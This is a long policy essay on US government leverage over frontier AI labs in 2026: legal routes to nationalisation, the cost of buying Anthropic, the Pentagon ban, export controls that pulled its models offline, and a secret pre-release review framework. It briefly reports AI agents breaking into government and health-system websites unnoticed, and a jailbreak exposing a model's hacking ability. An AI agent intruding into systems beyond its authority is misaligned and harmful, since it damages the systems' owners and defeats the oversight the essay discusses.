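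The president couldn't impose this alone. The ordinary classification system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it applies to a lab's classified contracts but not its private research. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to grant the power explicitly. A ban on publishing research would also be a prior restraint (a restriction on speech before it takes place). Judges presume such bans are unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, so the government could restrict weights more easily.

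The one famous test of the nuclear rules came in 1979, when a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. Secrecy would be harder to enforce for AI, because a researcher can share a method from a personal computer and others can try it without having to obtain a material like uranium.

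Besides imposing secrecy, the 1946 law gave the government ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it. Private companies could not own nuclear reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. This is the clearest American precedent for putting a whole technology under state ownership, but the government had paid for most of that industry itself, so it had few private owners to compensate.

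### When presidents seized companies

President Wilson took over most of the country's railways in December 1917, when war traffic had jammed them, under a 1916 law that allowed wartime seizures of transport systems. The shareholders kept their shares, and Congress promised the companies yearly payments based on their average operating income over the three years to June 1917. Officials ran the railways as one system until March 1920 and then returned them. This cost the Treasury more than $1 billion. Aschenbrenner's merger of the labs could work similarly, but the payment formula would suit AI badly because a lab with three years of losses would get nothing.

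During the Second World War the government seized dozens of plants and mines, mostly to end labour disputes. In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, President Roosevelt sent soldiers to reopen a California aircraft factory shut by a strike. Congress gave him explicit authority for such seizures in 1943. The existing managers often kept running the business, and the owners got it back when the dispute ended.

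In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three that June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which judges still rely on, that presidential power is greatest when Congress has approved the action and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

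Truman could instead have used Title II of the original DPA, which let the government requisition materials, property and facilities (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Production Act*), but his lawyers considered its procedures too slow for the crisis. Congress let that title lapse on 30 June 1953, according to Congressional Research Service testimony (2024), so a president who seized a lab by executive order today could not use it.

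Two narrower seizure laws are still in force. One, from 1948, applies when a company refuses an order for articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. The other applies in wartime or when war is imminent, and covers plants that can make weapons or necessary military supplies. The government might try to use either against a lab, especially during the fighting with Iran, but it would have to persuade a judge that laws written for factories cover a general-purpose model with millions of civilian users.

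### Eminent domain and a new act of Congress

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use. Judges interpret "public use" broadly, so national security would easily qualify. But federal officials can use the power only where Congress has authorised it, and the general statutes cover land and buildings. The government might be able to use those statutes to take data centres, many of which belong to cloud companies, but not a lab's shares or its model.

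Congress could authorise officials to take only a model's weights. The government would still have to pay, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. If the government took one copy for its own use and kept it secret, the lab could still sell access to the model, so fair compensation might be closer to a licence fee than to the value of the company. This would be much cheaper than nationalisation, but the government would soon need a copy of the next model too.

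Congress could also pass a new act transferring the whole company to the government, but the act could not force the staff to stay, since the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. It would also need wide political support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, and Trump can veto what they pass. Through a procedure called reconciliation, the Senate can approve some spending by a simple majority. That might provide the money to buy a lab, but probably not the rules for running it.

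Congress can still move quickly in a crisis. In 2008 it approved $700 billion for the financial system two weeks after the Treasury asked.

### The price of one lab

The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to pay fair market value on the day it takes the property. For a listed company, a court would start with the share price. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, when its shares closed 17% above their offer price, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). On 4 December, according to Fortune, they stood about 45% above the offer price. The value of the whole company was therefore:

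$1.75 trillion ÷ 1.17 × 1.45 ≈ $2.17 trillion

The federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so buying Anthropic would cost about as much as it spends in nearly four months.

| Purchase | Price | Share of a year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at its offer price | $1.50 trillion | 21% |
| Anthropic at its price on 4 December | $2.17 trillion | 31% |
| Anthropic on 4 December, with a 30% premium | $2.82 trillion | 40% |
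| Anthropic on 4 December, plus OpenAI at its November valuation | $3.42 trillion | 49% |

The government would pay the premium in a negotiated purchase, because shareholders usually want more than the market price to give up a company. They would not have that bargaining power in a forced sale. The total cost would also depend on the date. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of listing, so moving the purchase by two weeks could have changed the total by almost $700 billion.

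Anthropic alone would cost $2.17 trillion, about twice the Senate's proposed defence spending bill for 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts that bill at $1.07 trillion, or 3.22% of national income. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the administration's defence request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. That is about 2% of Anthropic's price. The government would almost certainly borrow the money to buy Anthropic, which at 4% interest would cost about $87 billion a year. The Treasury would then own a company that it might later sell.

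Even $2.17 trillion would not buy control under Anthropic's current rules, because of the founders' special share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Congress would have to override these arrangements or take the special share as well. That share has no claim on profits, so a court would have to decide what control alone is worth at a frontier lab. The share price already reflects Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of contractual commitments, but on the assumption that customers keep paying. If they left after a takeover, the Treasury would have to cover the shortfall.

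Taking over the research without buying the shares would cost much less at the start. As with the railways, the government would owe something like rent, which at an illustrative 7% of market value would be about $150 billion a year, or 2% of federal spending. The owners could claim more if the government returned the lab damaged. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the Army owed a laundry's owners for the customers they lost while it occupied their plant. If a lab's researchers left during the takeover, its owners would have a much larger claim than the laundry's.

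### Whether regulation would lower the price

The government might pay less for a lab if it regulated the lab heavily before taking it over. If release controls cut Anthropic's market value by 40%, the price would fall from $2.17 trillion to $1.30 trillion. Judges generally value property under the rules already in force, so when a state takes land that a city has zoned only for farming, it pays the price of farmland. A genuine safety rule that applied to every lab would probably lower the compensation in the same way.

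The shareholders would also find it hard to recover that loss. In 1942 federal officials ordered many gold mines to close so that miners would move to more useful work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the owners were due no compensation, because the government had never taken possession of the mines. In 1951 it had upheld compensation for a coal company whose mine the government took over during a wartime labour dispute, though the award was only about $2,200. The government must therefore pay when it uses property in the owner's place, but may owe nothing when it only stops the owner from using it. A ban on large training runs might cost the Treasury nothing, even if it ruined a lab's business.

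Under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), regulation can require compensation if it goes too far. Judges consider how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. Owners seldom win such cases, but a company would have a better chance if the rules targeted it alone.

In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court also held that compensation must ignore any fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking. If officials threatened to seize a lab and its shares fell, the shareholders could ask for the price from before the threat. If new rules lowered the lab's value, internal memos describing those rules as a step towards a cheap takeover would help the shareholders' case. Regulation might also raise the price, if the leading labs could afford to comply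 and their smaller rivals couldn't.

A lab in financial trouble would be much cheaper to take over. In 2008 the government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for an emergency loan, and a large shareholder sued. A trial judge found in 2015 that the government had exceeded its powers but awarded nothing, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court later threw out the case on other grounds. By the trial judge's reasoning, the owners of a failing lab might get very little, and the main expense would be the lab's contracts for computing power. The government could reduce that expense by letting the company go through bankruptcy first, as it did with General Motors.

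## How Washington gained a say over private models in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw its two best models and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back. It did this without buying a share in either company or asking Congress for a new law. Its influence came from several separate disputes, beginning with one over the military's use of Claude.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

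Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy. That September, it demanded to use the model for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* cites a court filing in which Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

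In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. Instead, on 27 February he and Trump announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the next day. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no milder measure would be enough. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred its contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

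The threat to use the Defense Production Act is hard to reconcile with the label, because the Act is for products that the country's defence needs and the label is for products too risky to use. Both make more sense as ways to pressure a supplier that had refused a demand.

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the designations. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that a company openly enforcing its contract terms does not fit that definition. She also found that the government wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reported.

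The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law applied to a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

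On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had applied a law aimed at hostile foreigners to every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided as of 20 November, when Morse wrote, and the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contractors' work in the meantime.

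The Pentagon punished Anthropic for its refusal but did not get Claude on the terms it wanted. The ban did not cut all ties at once, as the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos in June. The appeals court's reasoning could matter more than the ban. If that reasoning stands, officials can treat a lab's training choices as grounds for excluding it from defence work, so any lab that wants military customers has a reason to consult the Pentagon before it trains a model to refuse something.

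### The order of 2 June

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials wanted to see such models early so that banks, hospitals and utilities could fix their software before attackers had the same tools. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised his worries about the financial system with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right*. An early draft of Trump's executive order would have made the vetting mandatory.

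David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, warned Trump that the order would slow innovation, and Trump called off the signing in May, hours before it was due. The dispute was partly over how long the government could have a model before its release. The original draft allowed up to 90 days, while companies wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The two sides settled on 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter window and with keeping the scheme voluntary. It attributes the sentence ruling out licensing to Ryan Baasch, a deputy director of the National Economic Council.

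Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under it, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their skill at cyber operations. A lab can ask about a model while still developing it. If the model qualifies, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to anyone else. The lab and the government then choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

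The 30-day review comes before release to the trusted partners, although news reports described it as coming before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order doesn't limit how long a model can stay with those partners or give criteria for choosing them. The order also doesn't cite a statute as the basis for the scheme. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the order doesn't settle whose decision stands if officials and the lab still disagree on day 30. The lab could in theory release the model anyway, but it would have to expect retaliation.

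The labs welcomed the order, and Altman said it "gets the balance right". *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concluded that the administration still had little desire to regulate the industry. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department took action against Anthropic.

### Anthropic's models go offline

By June Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to selected organisations and a version called Fable 5 to the public. Amazon told Bessent about safety problems, apparently including a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use its full hacking ability. The administration asked Anthropic to pause the release, but Anthropic did not do so. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls.

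The letter told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. It said it had to do this to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were American.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted to block the model for everyone. An official's statement to Axios strongly supports that view. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. That condition would be necessary if the aim was to keep a hacking tool from everyone, rather than only to keep an American product from foreigners.

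On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, according to Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing*. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after they went offline.

Because of the Pentagon dispute, many people suspected that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic, which its allies denied. The timing lends the suspicion some support, since officials acted before the classified test in Trump's order could have existed. But later that month they also asked OpenAI, with which they had no such dispute, to hold back a model. Hostility to Anthropic may explain why the letter was so abrupt, but the worry about cyberattacks was probably real.

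### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch, but when it showed officials the model and its release plans, they asked it to start with a smaller release. On 26 June it released a "limited preview" to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news". The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", but that going along with it was the best way to reach a wider release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

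The Commerce Department got OpenAI's agreement without sending it a letter. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that what happened to Anthropic was threat enough. That is plausible, though OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it was on better terms with the administration and had supported the June order. Refusing certainly had worse consequences. Anthropic's customers lost, without notice, a model they were already using, while OpenAI's waited 12 days for a new release.

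Neither company had a published standard for its model to meet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained on the day of the preview that nobody knew the requirements, and that the administration did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with a broad release. In early July officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with the labs, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Stan (2026), *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*.

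### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and kept it secret. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. In September the White House science office released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration also agreed that month to produce more documents, but on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, withheld all 30 records it had found.

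The law requires an agency to list the records it withholds. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes this list. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority. The remaining 28 are messages to AI labs, nearly all emails, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes.

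These messages are the best evidence of how the system works. Labs evidently sent lists of customers, and officials replied with the names they had cleared. The earliest message is from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview and five weeks before the framework was ready, and the latest is from 17 September. So officials were clearing customers for unreleased models throughout the summer, well after the June emergency had passed. The list does not show which labs or models were involved, or whether officials rejected any customers.

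Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable, and secrecy makes favouritism in granting it hard to detect. Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute warned in June that the government could use the choice of partners against companies it disliked. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the Democratic National Committee. Neither offers evidence that such favouritism has occurred. The administration told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That claim is more credible for the details of the cyber test than for the rules of the scheme.

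### The commitment of 29 September

By late September, intrusions by AI agents had given governments a new reason for alarm about the labs. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission websites in the middle of the year. It had not noticed until outside researchers found the intrusions. Australia's prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had broken into the country's public health system portal. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes these incidents and the White House lunch that followed.

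At the lunch, on 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, including whether they break into other systems
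- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board directors to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories added that it might "make sense to codify these steps" later. As Görgen points out, no public authority receives the audit reports. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not specify them. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, might still pursue a company that misled customers about its audits. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considered the document a positive step in many ways but found that it left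 other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The September commitment was much weaker than the June letter, even though the incidents before it were more serious than a reported jailbreak. The government had told one company what to do in June, but now it asked six companies to supervise themselves, while some of their chief executives were asking for firmer rules.

### The Super Intelligence Force

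On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's approach to AI, which he had ordered officials to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Clayton said the group had 120 days to report on the risks of AI and what role the government should play, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027.

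Trump had promised in September that the government would not "hinder or stifle" the industry but would "watch over it, as it grows". Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority he had, or whether it included reviewing the most advanced models. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports both remarks.

The government has few people who can do such reviews. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its findings, and the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. The NSA has far more expertise, but its job under the June order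 is to test cyber ability. The federal cybersecurity agency, which shares responsibility for the process, has lost a third of its staff under Trump.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, argues that the administration built a *de facto* licensing system in the summer of 2026. Such a system is formally voluntary, but labs do not release a model without the government's assent. Conner accepts that no single step created it and points to the combination of export controls on one lab, a request to another, approval from officials and a secret framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in October in the legal outlet Lawfare, lists what the secrecy leaves unclear, including which models the framework covers.

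The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation independently reached the same conclusion. In a commentary on 26 June, it described the June order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Agreement between two organisations with such different politics is some evidence for the conclusion, although both also disliked the administration's approach.

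The administration denies that it licenses models. On the day Trump signed the order, Sacks wrote that it "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime" (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026)). This overstates the clause, which provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory requirement. A later section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so Lutnick could use export controls ten days after the signing without contradicting the order. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in July that officials still stressed that the framework was voluntary, while its procedures, standards and definitions remained unpublished (HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026)).

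Conner's description is accurate for June and July, when one lab released a model against the government's wishes and had to withdraw it, and another waited for approval. The 28 messages suggest that some form of clearance continued until at least mid-September. The evidence for the autumn is thinner. OpenAI released new flagship models in September and November, but the rules are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether officials treated them as they had treated GPT-5.6.

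In an ordinary licensing system, the applicant also knows the standard, the agency has a deadline, and a court can review a refusal. This system has none of these features, so the labs depend on their relations with a few officials. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies and reported that Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had clashed over who should handle the matter.

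A lab might well defeat the system in court. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that judges would quickly block a permit requirement with no plausible basis in statute. But litigation is slow compared with the delays so far. Anthropic waited more than five months for Judge Lin's August ruling on the Pentagon's label, whereas its models were offline for 19 days. A company that expects approval within weeks has little to gain from suing, so the system can survive even if it is unlawful.

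The same article suggests that the leading labs may even prefer it. A government that decides who counts as a trusted partner can protect established companies from new competitors, and companies with good access to the White House may expect more from officials' discretion than from a law that treats everyone alike. This would help explain the warm reception of the June order. The explanation doesn't fit Anthropic well, since it had poor relations with the administration and a discretionary government decision left it without its best products for almost three weeks.

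### Control over release, but not over research

The government's new influence is very uneven.

| Power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public release | Two labs gave way in June, one of them under orders |
| Choice of early customers | Officials cleared partners from June to September |
| Testing before release | Up to 30 days with a covered model, if the lab agrees |
| Military uses | The Pentagon can exclude a supplier but has not made Anthropic change its terms |
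| Internal use of unreleased models | No known control, apart from the brief ban on Anthropic's foreign staff |
| Choice of what to train | No known control |
| Votes or board seats | None |

The June order's process leaves out internal use. The 30 days count back from the date a lab plans to give a model to its partners, so the period never begins if the lab keeps the model for its own research. The NSA's test also measures skill at cyber operations, so a model that was very good at designing better AI but mediocre at hacking would not qualify as covered. A lab can ask for an assessment during development, but it does not have to. The secret framework might go further than the order, though at seven pages it can't be very detailed.

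As a side effect, the letter of 12 June cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two best models, though American employees could still use them. This must have disrupted Anthropic's research, since Claude was already writing most of the company's code. Officials could therefore use export controls to slow a lab's research, but only by shutting out its foreign staff, and they still could not decide what the other staff worked on.

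Of these measures, only the September commitment deals directly with models in development, because it covers training as well as release. Under it, the information goes to the company's own board, so if an internal model began to improve its successors much faster than expected, the directors and the auditor might learn of it without being obliged to tell the government.

This gap matters because the research is where AI is accelerating, and METR saw the clearest signs of that in models Anthropic had not released. Officials who tightly control releases could still be months behind in knowing what the labs can do, and delaying a release would not necessarily slow the research.

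### A substitute for a takeover, or a step towards one

Partial control could make nationalisation less likely by giving officials what they want with fewer drawbacks. The events of the summer fit this reading well. Officials worried that a new model would help attackers before the country's defences were ready, so they got a delay, used it, and then let both companies proceed. Each episode lasted less than three weeks. The government paid no compensation, lost no researchers and did not have to run a company. Officials could have done little more about Fable if the government had owned Anthropic in June than they did with a letter.

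Officials' statements since then support the same conclusion. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that he expected "mechanisms developed in dialogue, just like there are in other industries", and cited the risk models that banks developed with their regulators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *President Donald Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force AI task force*. Examiners supervise American banks closely and read their internal records, but the banks remain private.

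The other reading is that the government is acquiring the means to take over the labs, whether or not anyone intends to use them. The June order created a classified benchmark for deciding which models count as covered, and over the summer officials got used to approving which customers could have such a model early. *What Trump AI EO Got Right* praises the June order as scaffolding for a mandatory review system. A later administration could build on it, and the labs would already be used to asking for permission. On The Cairo Review's four-stage scale of growing control, Washington moved from visibility to conditional permission in about a month.

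The government's response to the September incidents, though, suggests that it was not moving steadily towards a takeover. AI agents had entered federal websites, the labs' own leaders were asking for limits, and the administration had shown in June how much it could do with one letter. Yet it chose to let the labs police themselves. It had also cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and left its main testing centre without a permanent director, whereas a government preparing to direct AI research would presumably be hiring people who understand it.

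The record therefore supports the first reading when the problem is a model headed for public release. It offers much less evidence about a danger that arises inside a lab. Suppose officials learned next year that a company had automated its research and was several generations ahead of anything it had released. They could not delay a release, because the company would not be planning one. The Defense Production Act would let them demand information, and export controls would let them bar foreign staff, but none of the arrangements made in 2026 would let them slow or steer the work. Because their usual powers would not be enough, they might resort to a much stronger one.

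Officials could reduce that risk by extending their access to unreleased models while relations with the labs are fairly calm. Clayton's report, which is to review how companies tell the government about breaches and other incidents, gives them an early opportunity. The labs might accept a rule requiring this more readily than the June delays, since they would give up some secrecy without losing sales.

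## What keeps the labs in private hands

Officials who can already delay a model's release have less reason to take over the company that makes it. Six other things have helped keep the labs private. The labs raise money that the government would have to ask Congress for, their researchers can quit, and they compete with one another for government customers. They also need permits, power and chips, so they tend to do what officials want before anyone forces them to. The last two factors are political resistance and the gradual pace of progress. Any of the seven could fail, and some would probably fail together.

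### Private capital

A frontier lab spends tens of billions of dollars a year, and private investors can supply that money without a vote in Congress. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 was the largest stock-market debut on record. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reported that the company sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, and existing owners sold another 24 million. Suppliers and partners bought another $26 billion of stock from Anthropic, which expected to receive about $104.8 billion in total after fees. The administration's defence request for 2027 included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, less than half as much. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, said in June that it would increase its share offerings to $84.75 billion, according to CNA's *Explainer-Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI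 firms*.

The state's advantage is that it can borrow cheaply. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade and that its junior debt yields around 8.5%, roughly twice what the Treasury pays. But Anthropic has relied mainly on equity investors. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131 billion.

More than $450 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments falls due by 2030, and about as much again by 2045, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic IPO: AI firm prices shares at $83*. At the end of September the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. The share sale brings this to about $251 billion, a little over half of what falls due by 2030. Customers were paying at a rate of $81 billion a year in October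 and could cover much of the rest, but Anthropic also has to pay salaries and other costs.

The lab would still owe most of these bills under state ownership. In September, Reuters saw a draft prospectus with a lower total of $518 billion. About 80% of that sum was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. For instance, if Anthropic uses less of Google's computing power than it agreed to, it must pay Google the difference. A government that took over the lab and drove away its customers would owe the suppliers nearly as much as before.

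If investors lost faith in AI, the same contracts could lead the government to intervene. Under a $63 billion deal from October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would owe $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. UA.News puts Broadcom's maximum liability at about $43 billion. It also cites a warning from the finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

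In November 2025 David Sacks, then at the White House, promised "no federal bailout for AI". He said that if a leading lab failed, others would take its place, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025). The promise is believable if only one lab fails, because its rivals would want its chips and staff. It would be hard to keep if every lab ran out of money at once and the losses spread to banks and chipmakers. The government could respond with loans alone, but when it rescued General Motors and AIG it took most of the shares.

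A disaster could ruin a lab even if investors were still keen to fund it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If the victims' claims exceeded the company's value, only the government could pay them, and it might well demand control of the lab in return.

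### Staff who can leave

A government can buy shares, chips and data centres, but it can't make researchers stay. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* gives the fullest account of what might follow. In it, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that while steelmakers know how to make steel, nobody has a reliable recipe for the next frontier model. Training runs succeed or disappoint for reasons staff can't explain, and much depends on the unwritten knowledge of a few specialists who are used to working together. Meta hired leading researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and by early 2026 it still hadn't caught up.

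The essay includes an invented scenario in which the government forces Anthropic to retrain Claude without its refusals. Nobody protests openly, but people stop working late, communicate more formally and write memos to protect themselves, so the new version takes twice as long as usual. Over the next month three or four important people resign, probably starting with senior researchers in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Managers reorganise the teams, which slows unrelated projects too. The company's valuation then falls, and it struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government guarantees the company's debts in exchange for board seats and more classified work, and ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

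A government takeover would be riskiest if it covered all the labs. In early 2026 jhallard estimated that American labs were about seven months ahead of Chinese labs. If a general takeover halved the rate of American progress while China's stayed the same, the lead would disappear in 14 months. Seizing only one lab would be less risky, because the others would keep going.

There is good evidence that staff could afford to leave. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites one estimate that about 2,800 Anthropic employees hold at least $1 million in vested shares, and another that 598 hold at least $100 million. The company had about 5,300 staff in September, so more than half may be millionaires. Californian employers can't enforce non-compete agreements, so a researcher can resign and join a rival. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees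 threatened to move to Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days.

It is less certain that researchers would leave because of a takeover. OpenAI's employees were defending a popular chief executive and had somewhere to go. During a war, or after a serious attack, many researchers might want to work for the government, as physicists did in the 1940s. One step in jhallard's argument has also looked weaker than expected. jhallard predicted that public fights with the government would frighten investors, yet less than nine months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the company went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Nolan reports that the company's filing listed possible nationalisation among its political risks, so investors had been warned. However, the Pentagon never forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, so the scenario remains largely untested.

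Automated research could remove this obstacle by making labs less dependent on their staff. jhallard expects AI to replace support, operations and finance staff first, then software engineers, and core researchers last, if at all. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers falls apart under government pressure, but if 15 executives supervise mostly automated research, officials can treat the lab much like an arms manufacturer, because they can replace the executives or threaten them with personal liability. jhallard thinks the most likely long-run outcome may be "nationalization by patience", in which the government waits until the labs have automated away the staff who could resist. Such a lab would be nationalised only if officials then decided what it trained.

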